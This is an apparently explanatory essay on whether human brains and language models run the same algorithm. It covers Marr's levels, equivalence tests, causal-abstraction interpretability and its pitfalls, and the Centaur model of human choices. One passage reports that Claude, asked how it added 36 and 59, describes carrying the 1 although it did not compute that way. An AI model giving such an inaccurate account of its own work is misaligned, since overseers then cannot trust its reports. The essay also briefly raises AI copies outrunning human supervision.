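# Do Human and Artificial Minds Run the Same Algorithm, and What Would That Mean for Copying?

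## The question and the terms it uses

It is an open question whether human thought and today's artificial intelligence (AI) use the same procedure. The question belongs partly to computer science and partly to cognitive science, the study of how minds process information. Much of the disagreement arises because people often mean different things by "the same procedure".

If a person and Claude, a large language model from the AI company Anthropic, are each asked to add 36 and 59, both can answer 95. (A large language model, or LLM, is a neural network that first learns to predict the next piece of text and usually gets further training afterwards.) They did the same thing in the sense that they gave the same answer to the same question, though the person used living cells and the model used computer chips. The more interesting question is whether they followed the same steps to get there.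 Even two people may use different steps. Someone who learned column addition at school adds 6 and 9, keeps the 5, carries the 1, and then adds 3, 5 and 1, while someone else adds 60 to 36 and takes away 1. Nobody could tell from the answer which method either of them used.

Machines can clearly do hard intellectual work. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, that he found by working with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day, and that AI has helped to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems since September. One of them concerns the Navier–Stokes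 equations of fluid flow. OpenAI published a solution in September, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger one on the day the Riemann proof was released, according to the newsletter Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

Nobody can yet say how the model found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard remarked that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But a proof is an output, and mathematicians may come to understand every line of it without knowing what procedure the model used to find it, or whether a human mathematician's search goes through similar steps.

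The question interests people partly because they think a procedure can be copied. If thinking is a procedure, engineers might get a machine to carry it out, and the copies might then run faster and in greater numbers than people can supervise. Each step of that reasoning is open to dispute, and it helps to know first what exactly would be copied.

### Function, algorithm and implementation

The usual way to distinguish the senses of "the same" comes from the computational neuroscientist David Marr. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) used the example of a supermarket cash register and described three levels at which one has to understand it.

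The most abstract level of description covers what the register does and why. The register adds, and addition maps each pair of numbers to a single number, such as (3, 4) to 7. It adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. The total should not change if the goods are rung up in a different order, or sorted into two piles and paid for separately. Together these conditions define addition, and they hold regardless of which numerals or method the register uses.

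Marr named this the computational level, and the name has confused readers ever since, because "computation" suggests steps and this level leaves the steps out. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess consciousness in AI systems, includes a warning on the point: Marr's computational level is the input–output mapping, whereas "computational functionalism" in the philosophy of mind concerns the processing that goes on in between. "Function" is the clearer word. A system's function is which output goes with which input, however the system works it out. (The word drops Marr's "why", which matters less when the aim is to compare two systems.)

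The algorithm, one level down, is the step-by-step procedure that computes the function, including its intermediate results. Marr also placed the choice of representation, the scheme for writing the information down, at this level. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each scheme makes some facts easy to read off and others hard. Powers of ten are obvious in Arabic numerals and powers of two in binary, while multiplication is difficult in Roman numerals.

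The choice of representation also affects the steps. Adding 36 and 59 in decimal, working from the right, produces a carry only in the first column. In binary, the same sum is 100100 + 111011 = 1011111, and only the last column produces a carry. The function is the same and so, loosely, is the rule ("add the columns, carry when a column overflows"), but the intermediate results differ. Whether this counts as one algorithm or two depends on how finely one describes the steps, which is a problem for any claim that a brain and a machine share an algorithm.

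The implementation is the physical stuff that carries out the algorithm. Marr thought that a child who adds from right to left and carries may well be using the same algorithm as a cash register's wires and transistors. He also gave the example of a machine that two engineers built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, which played tic-tac-toe by the same unbeatable method that many people had programmed into ordinary computers.

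The person and Claude differ in implementation. As Tosato, Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lost in Translation*, the brain works with electrochemical signals between cells, and a language model with arithmetic on silicon. Neither that difference nor the fact that they give the same answer settles whether they share an algorithm. Tosato and colleagues warn against inferring from human-like language that a model must process information as a brain does.

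The levels constrain one another a little. Marr observed that a brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, while a conventional computer of that time had roughly as many connections as logic gates. The brain's wiring therefore suits methods that do many things at once, rather than the step-by-step methods that suited those computers. This contrast is weaker now than it was in 1982, because the chips that run today's AI also do many calculations at once.

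The neuroscientist Jonathan Pillow taught Marr's levels for years before turning against them. Pillow (2024) objects that they seem inapplicable to many forms of inquiry and that Marr's own programme for explaining vision failed. The levels still work well for the more modest job of stating which kind of sameness someone is claiming, and cognitive scientists have begun to apply them directly to LLMs.

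### What a large language model is

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, called "neurons" by loose analogy with the brain, arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a stored number, adds up the results along with one more stored number, and passes the total through a simple fixed function f. A unit with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on therefore outputs f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The stored numbers, the w's and b's, are the network's weights. They determine how it behaves, and a large model has billions of them.

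Most leading models use a design called the transformer. The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the model use information from other tokens in proportion to their relevance. At the end of "36 + 59 =", for example, it can use what it has computed about the 36 and the 59. After the last layer, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next.

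The weights begin as random numbers, and pre-training sets them. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as predicting the next token from the ones before it. Suppose the training text contains "36 + 59 = 95" and the model gives the token 95 a probability of 0.2. A loss function measures how wrong the prediction was. It is normally L = −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the correct token, so the loss here is about 1.61. With a probability of 0.9, it would be about 0.11.

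The training program then adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing w with w − η × ∂L/∂w. Here ∂L/∂w is how fast the loss changes as that weight alone increases, and η is a small step size. This method is called gradient descent. Backpropagation efficiently computes all these derivatives together, working from the output layer back to the input.

Developers repeat this over an enormous amount of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training, using chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from checking whether the answer is right.

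Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate reasoning, a "chain of thought", before they answer. This complicates the comparison with people. The same model, with the same weights, can give 95 straight away or write out the columns and the carry first, and those may well be two different algorithms. Doing the sum mentally and doing it with pencil and paper differ in much the same way for a person.

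No one ever writes a rule for addition into the model. It has to learn some way of adding because doing so lowers its loss.

### Neurons, synapses and cortex

Caltech's *How Do Neurons Work and Change Over Time?* describes a biological neuron as a cell with three main parts: dendrites, a cell body and an axon. The branching dendrites receive signals from other neurons. A strong enough signal travels through the cell body and along the axon, a long extension of the cell. At the axon's end, it passes to the next neuron across a small specialised structure called the synapse.

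Synapses pass signals on, and they also store information because the strength of a connection can change, according to the review *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*. They are therefore the nearest thing in the brain to a network's weights, but the likeness is rough because a synapse is living tissue, not a single number in a computer's memory.

The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, with trillions of connections between them. But Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, reviewed the studies behind the neuron count and concluded that the true number could be anywhere between 61 and 99 billion.

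The cerebral cortex is the brain's folded outer layer. In humans, nearly all of it is neocortex, a sheet of tissue. *Length of the Neurogenic Period* gives the neocortex an area of 1,600 to 2,000 square centimetres and an average thickness of 2.6 millimetres. The cortex is very important for higher mental abilities, but *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that it holds only about 16 billion neurons, or 19 per cent of the brain's total.

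### Learning an algorithm and running one

People use "the underlying algorithm" to mean two things. One is the learning algorithm, the rule by which a system changes with experience, which for an LLM is gradient descent with backpropagation. The other is a learned algorithm, a procedure the system has acquired by learning, such as a way of adding two-digit numbers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a paper on AI safety, uses "learned algorithm" for the model that training produces, as distinct from the training process.

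The philosopher Daniel Rothschild makes the same distinction by speed in *The New Associationism* (2026). He describes an LLM as having slow learning, which adjusts its weights over vast quantities of data, and fast processing, which then applies the trained network to new inputs. The model computes 36 + 59 by fast processing, without changing its weights.

Marr wrote little about learning in his account of vision, which troubled his collaborator Tomaso Poggio. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Poggio (2012) proposed adding learning as a level above the original ones, and evolution above that, because evolution produced the brain's ways of learning. At the end of the paper, he included a neater arrangement suggested by a colleague, Keith Nishihara. Learning has its own function, algorithm and physical mechanism, so one can describe all three levels twice, once for the skill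 and once for how the system acquired it.

Nishihara's arrangement is more useful for comparing people with machines because it separates the method a system uses from how the system acquired it. Marr's child and cash register may use the same algorithm for addition, but the child learned it from a teacher, while an engineer built it into the register. Two children whose brains presumably learn in the same way can also end up with different methods, one carrying and the other rounding to 60.

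The same holds for a person and an LLM. Rothschild grants that AI systems learn by rules with no known biological implementation. But even if the brain uses nothing like backpropagation, people and LLMs might still arrive at similar procedures for some tasks. They might also learn in similar ways and end up adding differently. The model's own account cannot settle which procedure it uses. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) found that Claude, when asked how it added 36 and 59, describes carrying the 1, although that is not how it got the answer.

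The distinction also matters for copying. Poggio observed that someone who knows how to make a machine learn a skill can reproduce the skill without understanding the algorithm the machine ends up using. LLM developers are in that position. They wrote the learning algorithm but are still working out what their models learned from it, studying a few short tasks at a time.

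## When two systems run the same algorithm

A person and a machine can give the same answers using different algorithms, so showing that they run the same one takes a stricter standard than matching answers. Cognitive scientists needed such a standard for their computer models of the mind decades before LLMs existed. In 1984, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two ways a model could match a person. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to today's AI.

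Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function. The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, checks only for weak equivalence. Two systems are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and have the same functional architecture, meaning the same set of basic operations. A machine that multiplies in a single built-in operation is not strongly equivalent to one that has to build each multiplication out of additions, even if they otherwise follow the same instructions.

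Richardson and colleagues set strong equivalence aside as a goal for AI. They think that a transformer trained on text is unlikely to run the same algorithm as a brain and has no need to, and that part of the value of another kind of intelligence is that it works differently. But they find weak equivalence too lax, because it would let in a model like Centaur, which predicts people's choices in psychology experiments without, they argue, reaching them as people do. So they propose a grade in between. Two systems match in this sense to the extent that their activity shares seven features: trial and revision, returning to the same material over time, coping with uncertainty, responding to feedback from the material, judging which problems are worth pursuing, answering to other people, and changing through practice. (Confusingly, they call this middle grade "strong" and rename Pylyshyn's standard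 "hard". Pylyshyn's usage is older, and it is simpler to keep "strong equivalence" for what he meant.)

The middle grade is useful for asking whether an AI agent works on a long problem as a person would. Richardson and colleagues conclude that current agents have some of the features and only appear to have others, and that none of them frames the problem it is solving. But systems that share the features may not use the same steps. Two people with all seven may still add 36 and 59 differently, and even a honeybee swarm choosing a nest site counts as going through the same cycle of trial, resistance and revision. The case for dropping Pylyshyn's standard is also somewhat hasty. A transformer and a brain surely differ as wholes, but they might still use the same steps on a particular task, and researchers can investigate that one task at a time.

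### Why "the same algorithm" has no exact definition

Strong equivalence assumes that there is a fact about when two procedures are the same algorithm. The logician Richard Shore once asked for a precise definition of when two algorithms are the same, but listed this among problems that were "probably pie-in-the-sky". Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, argue that no such definition exists.

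One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. In the version most people learn, you divide the larger number by the smaller, replace the larger number with the remainder, and repeat until the remainder is 0. For 1071 and 462 this takes three steps:

- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

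The answer is 21. Euclid's own version was closer to repeated subtraction, in which you take the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. The pairs are (1071, 462), (609, 462), (147, 462), (147, 315), (147, 168), (147, 21), (126, 21), (105, 21), (84, 21), (63, 21), (42, 21) and (21, 21). After eleven subtractions, the answer is again 21.

Mathematicians call both the subtraction and division versions the Euclidean algorithm, though it is easy to argue that they are different algorithms, since the subtraction version is slower and a child who has not learned to divide can use it. The division version just combines a run of subtractions into one step. On a Turing machine (a very simple abstract computer) that writes each number as a row of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions become the same program.

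Whether two systems run the same algorithm depends on the level of description, as it does with decimal and binary addition. Probably no two people share an algorithm for anything if we describe them neuron by neuron, but any two people who can add share an algorithm for addition if we describe only their answers.

Blass and colleagues consider an exact relation, which they call behavioural equivalence. Two programs are behaviourally equivalent if they have the same possible states, the same starting states and the same rule for getting from one state to the next. This is too strict a test for whether two programs run the same algorithm. The two versions of Euclid's algorithm fail it, and so do two copies of a program that differ only in the names of their variables.

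Whether two programs count as running the same algorithm also depends on your purpose. When one program's output feeds into a second, you can store the whole output, which is quick but uses a lot of memory, or recompute each character whenever the second program needs it, which saves memory but takes much longer. Someone with a large computer and time to spare may regard this difference as a detail, but on a small device it may determine whether the program can run at all.

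The definition still has a problem even when we fix one person and one purpose. Exact sameness has to be transitive, meaning that if A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Blass and colleagues give several chains of small changes that cast doubt on whether the definition meets this requirement. Quicksort puts a list in order by picking one item, dividing the others into those that belong before it and those that belong after it, and repeating this on each part. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place among those already in order. Programmers often combine them by stopping quicksort once a part has M or fewer items and finishing with insertion sort.

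For a list of 100 items, quicksort does essentially all the sorting when M is 1, and insertion sort does when M is 100. Hardly anyone would say that changing M from 10 to 11 creates a new algorithm, yet 99 changes of that size lead from quicksort to insertion sort. Andreas Blass sorts his students' exam papers with a similar mixture, putting small stacks in order by insertion and then merging them in pairs. Varying the size of the stacks leads from insertion sort to mergesort, which works by merging alone. If each small change left the algorithm the same, the two chains together would make quicksort, insertion sort and mergesort all the same algorithm.

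Quicksort and insertion sort are clearly different algorithms, but no exact line separates them, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap. The claim that a brain and a machine run the same algorithm is therefore incomplete unless one states the level of description and the purpose of the comparison.

### Testing for an algorithm inside a network

Blass and colleagues could read the programs they compared, but an LLM comes with no such program, so researchers have to guess an algorithm and test whether the network runs it. The most developed test is causal abstraction. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) present it as a general theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a complicated network, and they place it at Marr's algorithmic level.

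A researcher may be able to train a small decoder to read a quantity from the network's activity even if the network doesn't use that quantity. Successful decoding is therefore not enough for causal abstraction, which also requires that changing the state has the effect the algorithm predicts.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The researcher first writes down a hypothesis, for example that the network computes S = x + y and then adds z. Next comes a guess about where in the network S sits, a group of units that we can call L. The guess then has to pass an experiment called an interchange intervention:

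1. Run the algorithm on (1, 2, 3). S is 3 and the answer is 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6). S is 9.
3. Go back to (1, 2, 3), but replace S with the 9 from the other run. The algorithm now gives 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Do the same to the network. Run it on (4, 5, 6), copy the activity at L, and paste it into the run on (1, 2, 3). If L really holds x + y, the network should also give 12.

One swap is weak evidence that L holds x + y. If L held y + z instead, the pasted value would be 11, the network would add x = 1, and the output would still be 12. With (4, 5, 9) as the second input, the output would be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 if L holds x + y, but 1 + 5 + 9 = 15 if it holds y + z. The definition therefore requires the network and the algorithm to agree for every pair of inputs. In practice, researchers test a large sample of swaps and report the share on which the two agree, called the interchange intervention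 accuracy.

The same paper applies the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. One, built on the language model BERT, got 88 per cent of a hard test right, and its internal states partly matched the tree-like steps of a logical algorithm. A simpler network that scored 46 per cent showed no such match.

The guess about where a variable is stored need not pick out separate neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show why with a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden units, H₁ and H₂, hold the input pair rotated by 20 degrees. It answers "true" if H₁ + H₂ − 1.8 is above zero, which gives the right answer in every case. Suppose that H₁ stands for p. On the input (0, 1), the units hold about −0.34 and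 0.94. Replacing the H₁ value with the one from the input (1, 1), about 0.60, should make p true and therefore the answer true. But 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 is −0.26, so the network still answers "false".

The network seems to fail the test until we rotate the hidden values back by 20 degrees. The two new numbers are then exactly p and q, and every swap works. A rotation is a linear map, so each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones. Geiger and colleagues used gradient descent to search for the best rotation in a network trained to judge whether two pairs of items are both matched or both mismatched, that is, whether (w = x) has the same truth value as (y = z). They found a rotation under which the result of every swap agreed with an algorithm that computes each equality separately and then compares them.

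Even a perfect score needs interpreting. A second task, judging whether one word implies another (as "dog" implies "mammal"), also gave a score of 100 per cent. But the state that seemed to represent the relation between the two words turned out to represent the words themselves.

### How the test can become trivial

Whether the tiny "and" network passes depends on which map the researcher uses to read its states. This raises an awkward question about how much freedom the map should have. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with complete freedom the test is worthless, because any network then matches any algorithm for the task. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

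- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Each layer keeps all the information about the input, so that two different inputs never produce the same state.
- In each layer, there is some state that would lead to any given output.
- The network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The adding network helps show why the theorem holds. If each state comes from exactly one input, a completely unrestricted map can label the state produced by (1, 2, 3) as "x + y = 3", "y + z = 5", or anything else the algorithm requires. When the experimenter changes the label, the map can assign the new label to a state that makes the rest of the network produce the required output. The map itself is then carrying out the algorithm, so the match gives no information about the network.

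The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the assumption about keeping information, if one ignores rounding in real computers. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

They also showed that researchers can find such maps. They tested language models from the open Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million weights, on a task in which a sentence names two people, one gives something to the other, and the model must name the receiver. The candidate algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or second person named, and answers with the other one. The map, a small neural network, achieved a 100 per cent match on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. It also worked on the two smallest models, which never learn the task even with full training. These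 results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

When Sutter and colleagues fitted a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it with different names, the match collapsed. The map had apparently encoded facts about particular names instead of a general step. The maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, so testing on new cases catches the problem only if the new cases differ enough from those used for fitting.

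Hilary Putnam raised a version of this difficulty in 1988. According to *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), he argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. His argument relies on labeling the physical states afterwards. Suppose a rock warming in the sun passes through four physical states, and the automaton goes through A, B, A, B. If we label the rock's first and third states "A" and the others "B", the rock has run the automaton. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992. If they are right, saying that a brain runs some algorithm means nothing, since a rock runs it too.

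The usual reply is that running an algorithm takes more than passing through a sequence of states that someone can label. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) attributes this kind of reply to David Chalmers and describes it as a distinction between interpreting a system as computing and the system actually implementing the computation. A system implements a computation only if intervening on its parts would systematically change its later states. The labels on the rock describe what happened, but they don't determine what would have happened with another input.

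This reply works against the rock but not against the theorem, because an interchange intervention already tests what would have happened, and a free enough map passes that test. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that philosophers had presumed causal and counterfactual requirements would defeat the triviality arguments, but that these requirements fail to do so when maps are unconstrained. Still, the new problem is narrower than Putnam's, since it concerns systems that take in varied inputs, keep the information and turn it into outputs, which a rock does not do. The remedy is also different. The requirements on the system are already strict, so the map needs limits instead.

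### Limiting the map and comparing networks

An obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps, such as the rotation that worked for the tiny "and" network. The theorem does not apply to these. In the experiments of Sutter and colleagues, linear maps came close to a perfect match only on the fully trained Pythia model, and the match improved roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as one would want from a good test.

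But Sutter and colleagues do not claim a principled reason for choosing linear maps. Some of their linear maps scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even these had partly learned the task themselves. There is also growing evidence that some networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear test would miss. Sutter and colleagues advise using only linear maps where there is reason to think the relevant information is stored linearly, and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity case by case.

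Linear maps can also mislead by combining causally unrelated features of a network to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for, as *Parasite Features* (2026) reports from both theoretical analysis and experiments. In one case with a more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Such a false find does not prove that the real variable is absent, since the network may hold it in a form that the map cannot find.

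Even with quite restricted maps, several different explanations may pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and they found 85 different parts of it that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each part had about 536 consistent interpretations as logical steps. Starting from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect mappings into the network, including mappings for both algorithms.

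The problem grew with the size of the network and shrank when they trained one network on several logical tasks at once, up to about four. LLMs are much larger and learn far more tasks, so these results do not settle how bad the problem is for them. Méloux and colleagues point out that having several explanations is acceptable if the aim is to predict or control a network. It is a bigger problem if the aim is to find out whether a person and a machine use the same algorithm. If two incompatible algorithms both fit the machine perfectly, finding that one of them also fits people shows only that the machine might work as people do.

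Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid some of this trouble by comparing two networks directly, without naming the algorithm either one runs. They alter parts of each network that play no role in the task, which produces variants that should still work the same way. Then they check how well a linear map turns one network's internal states into another's. If the two networks share an algorithm, a network should be no closer to its own variants than to the other network. The result is a score from 0 to 1, which they call congruity.

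They first tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the numbers first and two that rely on counting or on finding duplicates, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate, so their behaviour hardly distinguished them. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting group and the others.

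On the task of naming the receiver, congruity averaged 0.73 among Pythia models and 0.92 among GPT-2 models, but was only 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that the families use different internal mechanisms, although two Pythia models were unexpectedly close to a GPT-2 model.

The comparison still depends on the choice of similarity measure and level of description. Sun and Toneva measure similarity with linear maps, and they prove that the level must be chosen before the networks are compared. If two networks only have to match at some level, any two with the same behaviour count as equivalent. This is a formal version of the earlier point about Euclid's algorithm.

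### Four graded tests

Since no single exact standard is available, it helps to ask separate questions that demand progressively more.

| Test | What has to match | How researchers check it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | The answers, including the mistakes | Give both systems the same inputs, including unfamiliar ones | The method behind the answers |
| Same internal representations | The information that each system holds on the way to an answer | Fit a simple map between their internal states and try it on new inputs | Whether the system uses the information, and how |
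| Same steps | The intermediate results and what each one affects | Swap internal states and compare the outcome with the algorithm's prediction | How the system acquired the steps |
| Same learning rule | How the system changes with experience | Compare how connections change during learning | Which procedure the system ends up with |

The behaviour test is a practical, slightly weaker version of weak equivalence, because researchers can try only some of the possible inputs. The test of representations can pass systems whose steps differ. For example, two of the sorting algorithms that Sun and Toneva wrote both put the ten numbers in order and hold the sorted list, but one then checks that neighbouring numbers all differ by the same amount, while the other checks that odd and even numbers alternate.

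The test of steps comes closest to Pylyshyn's strong equivalence but does not establish it. Swaps can confirm that a network computes x + y and then adds z without showing how it computes x + y, or whether its basic operations resemble those of any other system. The test is also much easier to run on a machine. Geiger and colleagues note that researchers can measure and change every part of an artificial network with perfect precision, which nobody can do with a brain. When researchers compare the two, they therefore usually have strong evidence about the steps only for the network.

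The learning-rule test is the strictest about a system's history, but two systems can pass it and still fail the other tests. GPT-2 and Pythia models are both transformers that learned to predict the next token by gradient descent, yet the evidence indicates that they use different steps to name the receiver in a sentence.

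## What it shows when an AI behaves like a person

Behaviour is the easiest thing to compare, and cognitive psychologists have long inferred mental processes from it, so closely matching behaviour ought to be some evidence of similar processes. The strength of that evidence has been disputed since July 2025, when *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments.

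### A model trained on ten million choices

Binz and colleagues gathered data from 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. They rewrote each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, which button they pressed and what happened next. In one experiment, people learned by trial and error which trees to plant in two gardens. In others, they chose repeatedly between gambling machines that paid out differently.

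Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, an LLM from Meta with 70 billion weights. They left those weights unchanged and added new ones, 0.15 per cent as many, which they trained for about five days on a single chip to predict people's choices.

The researchers kept back 10 per cent of the participants for testing. They scored each model with the loss used in LLM training, applied to the choice the person made, so a lower score is better. Centaur averaged 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and a collection of specialised cognitive models 0.56. These averages mean that the models typically gave the person's choice a probability of about 64, 56 and 57 per cent respectively. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where a comparison was possible.

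A specialised cognitive model is a hypothesis about the steps people take, written as a few equations. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, for example, a gambler keeps a running estimate V of what each slot machine is worth. After each play, the estimate moves part of the way towards the payout r, becoming V + α(r − V), where α is the speed of learning. If α is 0.5 and a machine's estimate starts at 0.5, a payout of 1 raises it to 0.75, and a payout of 0 on the next play lowers it to 0.375. The gambler then usually picks the machine with the higher estimate. The model may be wrong, but it specifies particular intermediate results. Centaur predicts choices better, but nobody can read a procedure like this from its weights.

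Centaur also did well on experiments outside its training data. After training on a task about spaceships visiting planets, it predicted people's choices in a version about magic carpets with a loss of 0.51, against 0.61 for the specialised model. It had trained on tasks with two gambling machines and with more than three, and on a task with exactly three its loss was 0.42. The specialised model, with its settings carried over from a two-machine task, had a loss of 0.98, hardly better than guessing among three options (1.10). Centaur also beat plain Llama on logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data, though its loss was still high, at 1.65 against Llama's 1.92.

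So the success was not simply a matter of memorising particular people's answers. It is less clear what Centaur uses to make its predictions.

### Removing the instructions

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur fitted people best and changed the text in three ways. In one version, they deleted the instructions but kept the record of what happened. In another, they replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J, whatever came before or after. In the third, they deleted everything except the sequence of buttons the person had pressed.

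Liu and Ding reasoned that if Centaur understood the tasks, it should do badly without the instructions and should output J when told to. But it still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when it was given only the button presses. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as how often people repeat or alternate their choices.

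Some of these results have a more innocent explanation. The record of the tree-planting task still mentions each tree and the points it would have earned, so a reader could work out most of the task without the instructions. Centaur was also trained to predict what a person did next, and if the record shows someone pressing both buttons, predicting J every time would be a poor guess. The test with only button presses is harder to explain, because the specialised models had far more information and still predicted worse than Centaur in two cases. Even so, Centaur predicted significantly better with the full text than in any of the altered conditions, so it was using some of the context.

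Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute made a similar assessment in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*. He noted that Liu and Ding had tested only four tasks and had not refuted the wider programme, but thought they had done enough "to shift the burden of proof". Centaur's creators did not answer Live Science's questions before publication.

Richardson and colleagues also point to work on moral judgement in which small changes of wording altered how people interpreted a task but not how the model did, and the match between them broke down. This kind of failure is more damaging to the claim that the two share an algorithm, because people and a machine that followed the same steps should respond to the same change.

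### Predicting the next choice and playing alone

In most of these tests, Centaur sees everything a person has done so far and predicts one more choice. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* why this can make a model look better than it is. Suppose one of two machines pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and after 50 plays the odds swap. Someone who plays the first machine 55 times and then the second 45 times has noticed the swap and adapted. A model that always predicts the person will repeat their last choice gets 98 of the 99 later choices right, missing only the switch, but it would never switch if it played the game itself.

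Namazova and colleagues therefore let Centaur play alone, feeding its own choices back to it. On the swap task, Centaur predicted choices better than plain Llama did, though those choices came from a Rescorla–Wagner model, not from people. When it played alone, it adapted less well than Llama, and in some runs it never adapted. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data, requires people to discover an unstated rule and notice when it changes. Centaur made many more errors than people on this test, both keeping to an old rule for too long and abandoning correct rules.

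Binz and colleagues had run simulations of this kind and reported success. In the horizon task, which offers two gambling machines and either one free choice or six, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points against 52.8 for people, and it explored uncertain options to a similar degree. But Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not reproduce the effect the task was designed to measure, which is that people explore more when they have more choices left. Similar totals can come from different patterns of choices, but this does not fully reconcile the two findings, since both groups also looked at exploration, though they measured it differently.

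### Prediction and explanation

Better predictions would not satisfy every critic. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that a theory of the mind has to propose mechanisms, and that Centaur proposes none. A theory also has to rule out some results. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, but Orr and colleagues think a system like Centaur would fit such data just as readily. And if its predictions had been no better than chance, nobody would know whether to blame the data, the training method, the transformer or any of its 70 billion weights.

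Binz and colleagues' paper contains a partial answer to this objection. In a set of economic games, Centaur predicted people's choices 64 per cent of the time, but only 35 per cent when the choices came from an artificial player with matched statistics. The trained model therefore does not predict everything equally well. The objection still stands, though, because it concerns what the method could fit, and the same training on artificial players' choices might well have produced a good model of those players.

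Binz and colleagues say the next step is to turn Centaur into a theory, and they give an example of how it might help. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, who varied in reliability, had rated each one positively. Another LLM, DeepSeek-R1, produced the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this hypothesis did not. In those cases, people had chosen a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it.

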